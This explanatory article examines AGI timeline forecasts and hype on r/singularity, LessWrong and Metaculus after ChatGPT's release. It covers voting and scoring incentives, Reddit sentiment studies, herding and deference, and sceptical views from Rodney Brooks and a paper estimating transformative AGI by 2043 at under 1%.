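# AI timeline forecasts and hype in online communities after ChatGPT, 2022 to 2023

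## The forums, the events and the terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, though definitions differ. People also disagree about when AGI will exist, and those who follow the subject call a belief about this a timeline. On 30 November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that answers typed questions in fluent prose, and over the following year many contributors to online discussion of AI came to expect AGI within a few years. Some observers considered this hype, meaning enthusiasm that exceeds the evidence offered for it, while others thought the contributors had learned something.

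Much of the record comes from r/singularity, a Reddit forum; LessWrong, the main forum of the rationalist community; and Metaculus, where users assign probabilities to future events. These sites differ in who writes there and what writers gain by being right, so their forecast dates are different kinds of evidence.

### The communities and their incentives

Reddit consists of many thousands of themed communities, called subreddits. One of them, r/singularity, was created on 28 January 2008, according to *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (2025), a study of Reddit discussions. The singularity is a hypothetical point at which machines improve themselves so quickly that people can no longer follow or control the result. The novelist Vernor Vinge popularized the term and the futurist Ray Kurzweil predicted the event for 2045, so people in these circles were naming dates long before ChatGPT. *Emotional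 Support with Conversational AI* (2026), which sampled posts from eleven subreddits, describes r/singularity as a place to discuss AI and the future of humanity and to speculate about technological and existential change.

r/singularity was fairly small before ChatGPT. The Hive Index's *About r/singularity*, an entry in a directory of online communities, lists new members by year, with a total of about 129,000 by the end of 2021. It has no row for 2022, and the 1.6 million listed for 2023 may include people who joined the year before. *Excitements and Concerns in the Post-ChatGPT Era* (Qi, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives the membership as over 955,000 in the middle of 2023. The directory is a weak source, but the two counts are consistent, and by either one most members in mid-2023 had joined since the end of 2021. A shift in what people wrote there over that period may therefore reflect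 the arrival of new members rather than a change in existing members' views.

Qi and colleagues searched Reddit for AI keywords and collected 33,912 comments from 388 subreddits, written between 30 November 2022 and 8 June 2023. A fifth of these, 6,797 comments by 2,674 people, came from r/singularity, nearly three times as many as from r/technology, the next largest source. The collection must be a sample of six months of Reddit, so the proportions matter more than the totals. When they sorted the comments by topic with a clustering program, the largest group concerned consciousness and intelligence. A group on AGI and the GPT models held 701 comments, about 2% of the collection. Most comments were about other subjects, such as games, prompts, companies and jobs.

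Reddit users vote posts up or down, and the votes help decide what other readers see. A prediction gets its votes soon after it is posted, and the site does not score the author when the date arrives. Someone who wrote in 2023 that AGI was a year away could win approval at once and lose nothing on the site by being wrong. This gave users an incentive to predict bold dates, though it does not prove that bold dates won more votes. Growth may also have affected which posts became popular. *The subreddit size threshold*, an essay on LessWrong, points out that a new post in a small subreddit goes straight to the front page, where ordinary members vote on it, but in a large one it first sits on a separate page that only a small fraction of users visit. r/singularity probably crossed that threshold as it expanded. If so, a small group of habitual voters chose what everyone else read, and the subreddit's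 popular posts are a poor guide to what its average member believed.

LessWrong is smaller and more formal. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and human reasoning, founded it in 2009 as an offshoot of a group blog about correcting biases such as overconfidence. The rationalist community grew up around his essays there and now includes other blogs and local meetups. AI has been a central subject from early on. Posts from the AI Alignment Forum, where researchers discuss how to make AI systems safe, appear on LessWrong automatically, so professionals write alongside amateurs.

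LessWrong users also vote, but users with more karma have heavier votes. A user's karma is the sum of the votes on everything he or she has written. The site's table of vote strengths, by the user jimrandomh and others, lists an ordinary vote as one point, or two once the voter has 1,000 karma. A "strong" vote ranges from one point for a newcomer to ten at 25,000 karma and sixteen at 500,000. The site asks people to vote for what they want to see more of. In mid-2022 it added a second vote on comments, for agreement or disagreement, so readers could reward a good argument even if they rejected its conclusion. Posts did not get this second vote, so an essay about timelines had a single score, which made it hard to separate approval of the reasoning from agreement with the date. As on Reddit, people vote when they read the essay, before the outcome is known.

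Metaculus is a forecasting site started by the physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin. Its users give probabilities, rather than betting money as they would on a prediction market or stating preferences as in an opinion poll. Every question has resolution criteria, the written conditions for deciding when it has come true, and their wording matters a lot for a question such as the arrival of AGI. When a question asks for a date, each user assigns probabilities to the possible dates. The site then publishes a community prediction, the median of the users' forecasts with more weight given to recent ones.

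This pooled forecast is often more accurate than the individual forecasts in it, because their separate errors tend to cancel. Metaculus says this requires that the errors not all be in the same direction. If everyone on the site read the same excited news in December 2022 and became biased in the same direction, the median had that bias too. Because recent forecasts get more weight, users who return after a big announcement count for more than those who stay away. The published date can therefore move a long way even when many of the older forecasters have not changed their numbers.

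Metaculus scores its users on accuracy. Its *Scores FAQ* explains that the main score was once a points system that rewarded forecasters for beating both a fixed baseline and other users. Separate rankings replaced it in November 2023. *Metaculus introduces new forecast scores* describes one that adds up how much better than chance a user has done across many questions. Under all of these rules, forecasters do best on average by stating what they really believe, and each forecast counts in proportion to how long it stands.

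The weakness of scoring forecasts is that the scores arrive only when a question resolves, which for AGI could take decades. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) credit crowd forecasting with a strong record on well-specified, short-term questions. They doubt that the skill carries over to distant and unprecedented events, and they add that a particular kind of technologist may be overrepresented among the participants. A Metaculus user forecasting AGI in 2023 therefore had a reason to be careful that a Reddit user lacked, but had not yet had the feedback that careful forecasters need to become good at it.

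### From spring 2022 to the end of 2023

ChatGPT came in the middle of a run of releases. The exact dates for AI tools in the table come from *Public Perception of Generative AI on Twitter* (Miyazaki, Murayama and colleagues, 2023), which mostly dates tools by their first public test versions.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 March 2022 | Midjourney, a program that makes pictures from written descriptions |
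| April 2022 | Google presents PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) |
| May 2022 | DeepMind, Google's sister company, presents Gato, one network trained on about 600 tasks, including games and the control of a robot arm |
| 20 July 2022 | OpenAI's picture generator DALL·E 2, announced in April, opens for public testing |
| 22 August 2022 | Stable Diffusion, a picture generator that anyone can download and run |
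| 30 November 2022 | ChatGPT |
| 14 March 2023 | GPT-4, OpenAI's next and much stronger language model |
| 22 March 2023 | Open letter calling for a pause in training the largest models |
| September 2023 | Rumours online that OpenAI has already built AGI |
| November 2023 | OpenAI's board dismisses its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returns within days; reports of a project called Q* |

People who followed research closely had thus seen a good deal of progress before ChatGPT was released in November 2022. ChatGPT let many more people try a capable language model for themselves. Qi and colleagues cite an estimate that it had 100 million monthly users by January 2023.

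The open letter came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technology, which Aguirre of Metaculus had helped to found. It asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The rumours that autumn had much less basis. In September, Altman wrote on r/singularity that AGI had been "achieved internally", then edited the comment to say that he was joking. In November, after his dismissal, Reuters reported that some OpenAI staff saw Q* as a possible step towards AGI. Outsiders could not check this, and anyone who shortened a timeline in those weeks relied largely on hearsay.

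Talk about AI rose. Miyazaki and colleagues collected English-language Twitter posts from January 2019 to 26 March 2023 that named generative AI tools (programs that produce text, pictures or code). After removing bots and false matches, they had about 3.07 million posts. ChatGPT accounted for 1.75 million of these, although it had been out for less than four months. GPT-4 drew about 245,000 posts in the twelve days before the collection ended, slightly more than GPT-3 had drawn since June 2020.

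Counts like these cannot show whether interest in AI as a whole rose, since people may have just swapped one product name for another. The researchers therefore took a random tenth of all Twitter posts and counted the users who wrote "#AI" or "#ArtificialIntelligence" each week. The number stayed level until about December 2022 and then rose quickly. Google searches followed the same pattern.

However, much of the new talk had little to do with the technology. Miyazaki and colleagues sorted the posts into six topics, of which cryptocurrency grew most sharply in late 2022. Before ChatGPT, the words most typical of AI posts included "data" and "datascience". Afterwards, excluding tool names, they included "openai" but also "memecoins" and "binance", a cryptocurrency exchange. The tone of posts improved sharply only in the cryptocurrency topic, and the researchers suspect that promoters were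 using AI's popularity to attract attention. The study is good evidence that attention jumped when ChatGPT appeared, but it offers almost no evidence about timelines because none of the six topics concerned AGI.

### Median, range, calibration and bias

A Metaculus question that was not about AI illustrates the basic terms. In *How many subscribers will the Effective Altruism subreddit have* (2022), 31 forecasters predicted the size, on 1 January 2023, of a forum for a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good. The median of the community's forecast was about 22,230, meaning the forecasters collectively thought a higher figure as likely as a lower one. They put a 25% chance on fewer than 21,510 subscribers and a 25% chance on more than 23,070. The span between those two numbers is the interquartile range, which should contain the answer half the time. The actual count,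 about 22,000, fell within it.

In a forecast of when AGI will arrive, the median is the date by which arrival is as likely as not. The interquartile range runs from the date by which arrival has a 25% chance to the date by which it has a 75% chance. Reports on surveys instead use "interquartile range" for the spread between different people's answers, which can be narrow even when every respondent is very unsure.

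Calibration is the match between a forecaster's stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of many events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Measuring calibration therefore takes many forecasts, and readers can learn little about a forecaster from one good result.

Suppose that in early 2023 two people, Ruth and Tom, both name 2026 as the year of AGI. Their predictions can look identical in a forum thread, even if Ruth means she is 95% sure AGI will exist by the end of 2026 and Tom means he is 50% sure. Both may have predicted later dates until they tried ChatGPT. Forecasters call changing a prediction in response to evidence "updating".

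The logarithmic score, on which Metaculus bases its scores, puts a price on the difference. It is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

score = ln(*p*)

A perfect forecast scores 0, and all others score less. If AGI arrives by the end of 2026, Ruth scores ln(0.95), or −0.05, and Tom scores ln(0.5), or −0.69. If it does not, Ruth scores ln(0.05), or −3.00, because she gave that outcome only a 5% chance, while Tom again scores −0.69. Ruth therefore finishes 0.64 ahead of Tom if AGI arrives by then and 2.30 behind him if it does not. Her expected score is higher than his only if the true chance of AGI by the end of 2026 is above about 78%.

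Even if Ruth's forecast turned out wrong, that would not prove her overconfident, since a perfectly calibrated person still gets one in twenty such forecasts wrong. Overconfidence means stating more certainty than the record supports, whether the forecast is that AGI will come early or late. Someone who was 95% sure in 2023 that AGI could not arrive before 2060 may have been just as overconfident as Ruth.

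Early bias, the habit of expecting events sooner than they happen, is different from poor calibration. If AGI arrives in 2032, Tom's median of 2026 will have been six years too early, but he gave a 25% chance to dates after 2040, so 2032 is well inside his range. Ruth also named 2026, but she had all but ruled out 2032. Over a long record the two faults overlap, because a person whose medians are nearly always too early is also badly calibrated. No such record exists for AGI, because its arrival is a single event and so gives only one test, even if a thousand forum members predict it.

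Many people who posted dates in 2022 and 2023 gave no probability. If a post gives only a year, a reader can tell whether that year was too early, but not how confident the author was.

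## What people on r/singularity and LessWrong predicted

Some LessWrong contributors gave probabilities with their dates, and these forecasts were often more cautious than the titles of their posts. Researchers have measured the mood on r/singularity and journalists covered its best-known rumour, but neither counted how many members expected AGI by a given year.

### LessWrong in the weeks after ChatGPT

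*Updating my AI timelines*, a LessWrong post from early December 2022, records one of the stronger reactions to ChatGPT. Its author had complained of superficial, boilerplate replies. After trying ChatGPT and seeing results others posted on Twitter, the author judged it to be near the top of the range of ability that had seemed possible. Hardly any earlier language model had changed the author's mind as much.

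The forecast was still fairly distant. It was for transformative AI, meaning AI that could push growth in gross world product, the output of the whole world economy, above 30%. The author thought highly capable and dangerous AI could come well before that, so AGI might arrive much earlier. The forecast allowed for coordinated delays, unrelated catastrophes and a 15% chance of being fundamentally wrong about the subject, and the author expected many readers to find it too late. Without those possibilities, the author would "weakly bet" on transformative AI before 2039.

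If a weak bet means roughly even odds, and transformative AI does not arrive by 2039 in the case where the author is fundamentally wrong, the overall chance of it arriving by then is about 0.85 × 0.5, or 43%. The allowance for delays and catastrophes lowers it further. Anyone who repeated "2039" without the condition made the author sound more confident of an early date than they were.

One reader drew a different conclusion from what they called essentially the same observations. ChatGPT raised their estimate of the risk from AI but did not change their median forecast, which had already been between 2032 and 2042.

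Users of the Effective Altruism Forum, some of whom also use LessWrong, had a similar discussion that week, titled *Have your timelines changed as a result of ChatGPT?* One wrote that his timeline for AGI had not changed much, but that he now expected "semi-transformational narrow AI" sooner, meaning systems that disrupt society without matching human ability in every area. His example was education, where teachers would have to rethink homework and exams. That reply earned 29 points, so a cautious answer could win approval. Another user, who had seen earlier language models, hardly changed their forecast but said that short timelines had started to feel "a lot more real".

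Others in the thread asked what was actually new. One understood that GPT-3 could already do most of what ChatGPT did if the user wrote prompts more carefully. Another pointed out that OpenAI had released an improved version of GPT-3 about a week before ChatGPT, and had found it a bit better than its predecessor on a test of trivia questions. For people who knew the older models, ChatGPT was largely a better interface that brought a lot of public attention. Someone who first used a language model that December had much more to learn from it, and could reasonably change a forecast by more. The person whose forecast stayed the same while their feeling changed also shows why forum posts can mislead as evidence, since a thread can become more excited without anyone in it changing a forecast.

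### The "No Buffer" post

*Shortening Timelines*, subtitled "There's No Buffer Anymore" and posted on LessWrong on 11 February 2023, argued that two dates matter in a timeline, the median and the last date before which the chance of AGI is too small to worry about. The buffer is the time remaining until the second date. The post defined AGI as something that outperforms average trained humans on 90% of tasks and does not routinely give clearly false or incoherent answers.

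The author's median forecast for AGI had moved from the 2040s to the 2030s. The author did not consider this very significant, because society was unlikely to become much better at handling AGI between 2035 and 2045. The buffer had changed far more than the median.

| When the author held the view | Essentially no chance of AGI before | Buffer |
|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | 1 January 2029 | about 6.9 years |
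| October 2022 | 1 July 2027 | about 4.7 years |
| February 2023 | no such date | none |

The post puts the chance of AGI arriving in the nearly six years before January 2029 at around 3%, although its title could suggest that the author expected AGI at any moment. The author argued that a small chance calls for different behaviour from no chance, since a person who has ruled out AGI until 2029 can put off preparing for it.

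Even so, going from "essentially no chance" to 3% is a large update. If the earlier phrase meant one chance in a thousand, the odds rose about 31-fold, from 1:999 to 3:97. ChatGPT can account for only part of the lost buffer, because more than two years of it had already disappeared by October 2022, the month before ChatGPT's release. The author attributed the change to "recent events" in general.

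The author also acknowledged in the post that the estimates might be biased, since nearly everyone they knew of had shortened their timelines and their own updates had all gone the same way. This pattern has at least two possible explanations. The earlier forecasts may have been too late and needed repeated correction, or people may have been influencing one another.

One commenter argued that AGI by the post's definition already existed or nearly did, since ChatGPT could score 1,000, about the average, on the SAT, an American university entrance test. This overlooks the second half of the definition, as ChatGPT regularly made false statements fluently. The commenter preferred a stricter standard, AI that outperforms professionals at most tasks, for instance by writing better than a *New York Times* journalist. The commenter also thought that AI needed little further progress to beat the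 average person at most tasks, and gave "this level of AGI" about a 50% chance by 2030, without making clear which of the two levels this meant.

Another reply said that true intelligence might take a decade, several decades, or a hundred, or might come tomorrow. This prediction conveys urgency, but no outcome could prove it wrong.

### Louder claims, and modest ones

Some LessWrong contributors went much further. *2022 was the year AGI arrived, just don't call it that* drew a flat rejection from one reader, who wrote that AGI had not happened in 2022, "not even approximately, not even 'in a sense'". The reader said that AI systems showed flashes of human or superhuman performance in parts of drawing, programming and driving, but that they often failed abjectly and did not match people across even one of those fields. The reader conceded that true AGI might come in 2023 but strongly doubted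 it. Another reader broadly agreed but suggested giving the same conversational tests to a person with an IQ of about 83, so the disagreement was partly about which people a machine has to match.

In a joint LessWrong post, several contributors saw a significant probability of AGI in less than five years. They could think of no remaining obstacle that would last more than six months once people worked on it. They said others were reliably surprised to hear this, which suggests that their view was unusual among the people they talked to.

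People disagreed about whether such forecasts were overconfident. In a reply to another LessWrong post, *Against AGI timelines*, one reader declined to call someone overconfident for giving AGI a better than 80% chance within ten years. The reader held different beliefs, but argued that there is no default forecast to depart from, and that the arguments for long timelines are as sketchy as those for short ones. This is a fair answer to anyone who treats a late date as the neutral position, but a less persuasive defence of the 80% forecast. If the arguments on both sides are sketchy, it is more natural to spread the probability over many decades than to put most of it into one.

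Many predictions gave no date for AGI. On Tildes, a small general discussion site, a member suggested that everyone in the *2023 predictions thread* put a numerical confidence on each forecast. One participant predicted major advances from combining language models with themselves and with other technologies, and thought that a lot more people would start talking about AGI. This proved fairly accurate in 2023. That spring a developer released AutoGPT, a program in which a GPT model pursues a goal by writing its own next instructions. Many people tried it, but in a Reddit comment that Qi and colleagues reproduce, one user found that it was not really usable yet and that a plain prompt to ChatGPT or GPT-4 usually worked better.

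### The mood on Reddit

Two large studies of Reddit measured whether users wrote favourably about AI. Neither recorded when those users expected AGI, so both are better evidence about hype than about timelines.

To measure mood, Qi and colleagues had GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at its release, label each comment they had collected as positive, neutral or negative. To check its labels, two researchers separately labelled 200 of the comments. Their agreement had a kappa of 0.63, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Against the labels they then settled on together, the model scored 0.7 out of 1 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed and mistaken labels. The model therefore made enough errors to hide or create a slight lean towards positive or negative comments. The results for the ten subreddits with the most comments were as follows.

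| Subreddit | Comments | Authors | More common sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| r/singularity | 6,797 | 2,674 | positive |
| r/technology | 2,440 | 1,864 | negative |
| r/ArtificialInteligence | 1,761 | 846 | positive |
| r/Futurology | 1,498 | 1,020 | negative |
| r/artificial | 1,259 | 727 | negative |
| r/aiwars | 1,227 | 249 | negative |
| r/OpenAI | 1,177 | 736 | positive |
| r/wallstreetbets | 1,087 | 740 | positive |
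| r/ChatGPT | 853 | 593 | positive |
| r/slatestarcodex | 665 | 275 | negative |

r/singularity leaned positive, as its reputation would suggest. r/slatestarcodex, a forum for readers of a well-known rationalist blog and so a close neighbour of LessWrong, leaned negative. This fits the idea that the rationalists worried about AI while r/singularity looked forward to it, although 275 authors are not many. It does not tell us which group expected AGI sooner. A person who dreads AGI in 2026 writes negative comments, and a person who loves making pictures with Midjourney and never thinks about AGI writes positive ones. r/wallstreetbets, where people discuss risky bets on shares, leaned positive too.

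Reddit comments about AGI and the GPT models were more often positive than negative, while those about machine consciousness, jobs and art were more often negative. One critical commenter argued that GPT-4 relays information well without understanding any of it, and that AI would remain "just another marketing buzzword" until people learned what consciousness is.

The researchers also compared the language of seven subreddits they classed as technology-centred, including r/singularity, with that of the other three. They used LIWC, a program that counts words from set categories. The technology group used more positive language, about the same amount of negative language, and more words for both positive and negative emotions, which the researchers call polarisation. The gap was small. LIWC reports most scores as a percentage of all words, so the difference of 0.173 in positive tone means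 fewer than two extra positive words in a thousand. r/singularity supplied 44% of the technology group's comments, so the comparison reflects that forum more than technology forums in general.

*Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) covers a much longer period, using 668,063 posts from October 2022 to December 2025 in 20 subreddits about particular AI companies and their products, such as r/ChatGPT and r/ClaudeAI. It does not include r/singularity, so it serves as a comparison. A language model judged the attitude of each post that named a single AI system. It did better than in the earlier study, with an F1 of 0.82 on 150 posts that three people had also labelled.

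Across the whole period, 38% of posts on the product forums were negative and 20% were positive. This may be partly because people whose chatbot works have little reason to start a thread. The negative share of posts about OpenAI rose from 27% in late 2022 to 46% in late 2025, with most of the increase matched by a fall in neutral posts. In the roughly fourteen months between the releases of GPT-4 in March 2023 and its successor GPT-4o, negative posts became steadily more common and positive ones rarer. If hype was growing on r/singularity in the second half of 2023, people on the product forums did not share it.

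Rahimzadeh and colleagues also compared posts from before and after each major release. When OpenAI presented GPT-4o in May 2024, the share of posts about a gap between expectation and reality rose by 19.4 percentage points, the largest rise of any theme in the study. Users had watched a demonstration of live conversation by voice and video, then found that they could not use most of it yet. After GPT-5, the share of negative posts rose by 10.3 points and the share of positive ones fell by 3.5. After OpenAI's competitor Anthropic released Claude 4, the positive share rose by 5.3 points and the negative share fell by 10.5, largely because programmers liked the coding tool that came with it. Reactions to a new model therefore depended on what the company had promised and whether the product worked.

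The release of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is a useful comparison for r/singularity. Posts about DeepSeek's models rose from 119 before the release to 2,253 after it, and the negative share rose by 16 points. Most of the anger came from a new audience that ran into errors and overloaded servers, so few of the people complaining can have been disappointed regulars. A forum's mood can change sharply because different people are writing, which may have happened on r/singularity.

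### "AGI has been achieved internally"

The best-known statement about AGI on r/singularity was Sam Altman's joke that "AGI has been achieved internally", which he posted on 26 September 2023. *ChatGPT boss says he's created human-level AI, then says he's 'just memeing'* (Cuthbertson, 2023) reports that this was hours after OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would be able to "see, hear and speak". Altman then edited the comment to explain the joke, adding that "when AGI is achieved it will not be announced with a Reddit comment". An OpenAI researcher joined in with an AI-generated picture of the company's offices overflowing with paperclips, a reference to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a machine that destroys humanity to make as many paperclips as possible.

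Altman was repeating a sentence that a pseudonymous Twitter account had posted on 18 September and that many people had dismissed, according to *AGI Has Been Achieved Internally*, an article in the AI newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge. His comment gave the claim a much more authoritative source. A reader who saw it on Twitter, then on r/singularity and then in a newspaper might have thought the evidence was growing, when all three went back to the same pseudonymous post. The newsletter's position was that the claim was false, but that outsiders could not really know, partly because people disagree about what AGI is.

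The cycle repeated itself in January 2025, when rumours that OpenAI had secretly built AGI spread widely on X (formerly Twitter). Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations as rumors swirl*, describes how Altman stepped in to calm the hype. By July 2026 he was raising expectations himself, telling a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity". Riemer and Peter (2026) dispute this remark in *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI*. Forum members had good reason to listen to Altman because he saw OpenAI's unreleased work, but they also had to allow for his commercial interest and his sense of humour.

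### Whose dates people borrowed

LessWrong users also relied on shared sources. In October 2022, just before ChatGPT's release, Clarke asked users of LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum whose views on timelines they deferred to most, second-most and third-most (*Deference on AI timelines*, 2023). Ninety-one people answered.

The two most common answers were "myself", meaning the respondent's own independent impression, and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. Cotra had written a long report that estimated the arrival of transformative AI by comparing the computing power of machines with that of biological brains. Each of these answers came up at least twice as often as any other. Then came four more people:

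- Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for early dates
- Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback
- Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong
- Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy

Each of the four was named about twice as often as anyone further down the list. When Clarke gave three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third, the order changed a little but the overall results were similar.

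Clarke grouped Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano together because their forecasts depend on similar assumptions and arguments. He suspected that some of the less popular sources had taken their dates from the popular ones, so respondents may have relied on the popular sources more than their answers show. He was also surprised by how little weight respondents gave to Metaculus and to surveys of AI experts. He concluded that one person who talked to many people could shift the community's beliefs more than he had expected.

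The many answers of "myself" may overstate how many people had worked out their own view. Clarke suggested that such people may have been keener to respond, since having an independent view is considered cool. A reader added that some respondents might not admit even to themselves that they lacked one, and proposed retitling the results "Who do people claim to defer to?" The survey was open to anyone who saw the announcement, and Clarke doubted that it represented the forums as a whole. Another reader noted that the research group Epoch, in its own forecast weighting, had given more weight to Metaculus and Samotsvety, a team of experienced forecasters, and less to Cotra.

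### Why the loudest date is not the typical one

Several filters determine which predictions become most visible on a forum, and the first is whether people write at all. The r/singularity comments that Qi and colleagues studied came from 2,674 people, when the subreddit had more than 955,000 members. Even if the true number of people commenting on AI in those months was ten times higher, they would have made up less than 3% of the membership. Nobody knows what dates the other members had in mind, if any.

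As an example with invented numbers, suppose that 5% of a forum's members expect AGI within two years, and that they write about timelines ten times as often as everyone else. They would then write 34% of the posts about timelines. If voters are also twice as likely to lift posts with early dates to the front page, the group's share there would be 51%, and a visitor would conclude that half the forum expects AGI within two years. This could happen without anyone being dishonest or changing their mind.

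Lists of predictions also depend on what their compilers notice. A reader of *2023 in AI predictions*, a LessWrong list, complained that it consisted mainly of short timelines. The compiler replied that long timelines had seemed like the default and so had not stood out, while many people nearby were making specific, checkable predictions of early dates. A prediction like "AGI will exist by 2025" is easier to record and check than "not any time soon."

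As a subreddit grows, it produces more extreme predictions even if the mix of opinion stays the same. If one member in 10,000 is convinced that AGI will arrive this year, a subreddit of 129,000 has about 13 such people, and one of 955,000 has about 96, enough for a new post every few days. A regular reader would see a much larger number of extreme predictions in 2023 than in 2021 and might well infer that the community had become more extreme. The newcomers probably did differ from the older members, since many had come because of ChatGPT, but counting extreme posts isn't enough to determine by how much.

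Shared sources reduce the value of agreement. If the errors of any two forecasters have a correlation of ρ, the average of *n* forecasts is about as reliable as the average of this many independent ones:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

If the forecasts of the 91 people in Clarke's survey had a modest correlation of 0.1, they would be equivalent to about nine independent forecasts. A correlation of 0.5, which is possible if most of them took their dates from the same few people, would reduce that number to two.

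Herding can make this worse, because people also learn from what others have already said. One contributor to these discussions thought short timelines had become almost a default assumption among rationalists in Berkeley, California, mainly through "a social proof cascade", in which each person believes something because others appear to. Some trusted people kept their reasons private because they thought publishing them was dangerous, so it was hard to tell who had reasons at all. The contributor thought a fairly good public case for short timelines had since appeared.

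A cascade can form even when everyone reasons sensibly. Suppose forum members post in turn, each with a private hint about whether AGI will come soon or late, and each hint is right two times in three. The first two members both have a hint of "soon" and post "soon". The third has a hint of "late" but posts "soon" too, because the first two posts outweigh it. Everyone afterwards is in the same position, so a thousand more posts add no information. One time in nine, the first two hints are both wrong, and everyone who follows them is wrong too. Cascades can also favor late dates, and before 2022 this may have kept some people from saying that they expected AGI early.

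## Four views of the change in expectations

Herding may explain why forum members agreed with one another, but it does not show whether the dates they agreed on were reasonable. Some observers thought people had overreacted to a new product. Others thought people had learned something real from it, or that even the shortened timelines were too long. Still others doubted that the published forecasts were much evidence about AGI in either direction. These views overlap, and someone could consistently believe, for example, that r/singularity overreacted while Metaculus was too slow.

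### Overreaction

The roboticist Rodney Brooks made the best-known statement of the overreaction view. He has worked on AI since 1976, and each January he scores the dated predictions he made in 2018. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01*, published a month after ChatGPT's release, Brooks (2023) told readers to "calm down". He did not expect very powerful AI or an AI catastrophe soon. He wrote that large language models might "find a niche" but were not the foundation for generally intelligent systems.

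Brooks thinks people misjudge AI because they infer broad ability from a single performance, which works well with other people. Someone who can discuss an X-ray can almost certainly also look out of the window and describe the weather, but we can't infer the second ability from the first in a machine. On this account, ChatGPT's users saw it do something only a capable person could do and credited it with the rest of that person's abilities. Social media made this worse because admirers and critics both posted their most striking examples.

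One objection is that ChatGPT wrote code, summarised documents and answered exam questions, so a user who thought it fairly general was relying on more than one performance. Brooks replies that users cannot tell in advance which answers will be good, and so must keep checking. He was right about the products of early 2023, but unreliable systems can improve, so his reply is little help in predicting when AGI will arrive.

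The overreaction view also holds that ChatGPT contained little new technology. Brooks (2024) points out that the key paper behind large language models appeared in 2017. Forum users had also noted that GPT-3 could already do much the same for a skilled prompt writer, but one reader of *Updating my AI timelines* disagreed after testing an older GPT-3 model with a puzzle. In the puzzle, two people throw rocks at the same window and it breaks, and the model must say whether it would have broken if one of them had not thrown. The older model gave nonsense about half the time, while ChatGPT handled such questions well. Someone else later tried the puzzle on two GPT-3 models and a close relative of ChatGPT. All three answered it correctly but failed a similar puzzle about a slow policeman and a fast thief. With only two tries per question, this is weak evidence for either side.

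Brooks's main argument is that the hubris in 2023 about ChatGPT as a step towards imminent AGI was similar to the hubris in 2017 about self-driving cars. He had collected 23 dates by which car makers, their suppliers and taxi companies expected to have such cars. By January 2024, 17 of the dates had passed and no company had delivered. The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) adds Elon Musk's 2015 prediction that a fully autonomous Tesla would appear in 2018 and have regulators' approval by 2021. Neither happened on time. Enthusiasts had also expected deep learning, the method behind modern AI, to replace radiologists and truck drivers within a few years, but by 2023 both occupations were short of workers.

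A user called titotal made the same comparison in a March 2023 comment on *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (Leong, 2023), a post that appeared on both LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. He predicted that AGI would not arrive for at least ten years, and that an AI bubble like the dot-com boom would shrink once people found that deep learning did poorly without enormous datasets. He thought AI, like self-driving cars, would fail to take hold wherever mistakes cause serious damage.

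There are two good replies to the comparison. First, most chatbot mistakes do far less harm than a car crash, so language models can spread through offices while still unreliable. Second, self-driving cars did arrive. Fortune reported in November 2026, in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*, that Waymo's driverless cars were giving more than half a million rides a week. In 2018 Brooks had predicted that a driverless taxi service with pickup and drop-off anywhere in even part of a major American city would not exist before 2032. He might not concede the point, because he does not count a car as driverless if people help it remotely. Still, the car makers' mistake looks more like predicting too early a date than believing in something impossible. If AGI follows the same pattern, it will come some years after the dates enthusiasts named in 2023.

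ChatGPT's success also surprised Brooks. In January 2023 he thought the next big thing in AI might combine neural networks with older, rule-based methods. A year later he agreed that it was large language models, but he still denied that they brought AGI close. He also warned that another "AI winter", a collapse in funding and interest, might be near.

### The essay that put transformative AGI below 1%

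In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) argued numerically for long timelines. They wrote the essay for a contest run by Open Philanthropy, whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at about 10% to 45%. Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Sanders was an engineer at OpenAI with a good record in forecasting competitions.

The contest defined AGI roughly as AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all valuable tasks at about human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took this to mean systems already in large-scale use by 2043, which they called transformative AGI. Even self-driving vehicles that replaced every human driver would not meet this standard. They listed ten things that must all happen and estimated the chance of each, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

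| Step, by 2043 | Chance, given the earlier steps |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| They find a way for AGIs to learn faster than people | 40% |
| Running an AGI costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Companies make good, cheap robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
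| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% |

The product of these numbers is 0.4%. The lowest, for cost, comes from comparing computers with the brain. The authors guessed that an AGI would need about as much computation as a human brain, give or take a factor of 10,000. They estimated that computers were about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than brains, and expected hardware to improve by no more than about a hundredfold within 15 years.

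They acknowledge a well-known weakness in their method, which is that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated" to give a small result. Even ten steps at 80% each come to only 11%. They reply that they chose steps general enough to cover every plausible route, and that they assumed success at each step before estimating the next. For example, they expected chip factories to be built much faster in a world close to AGI than in an ordinary one.

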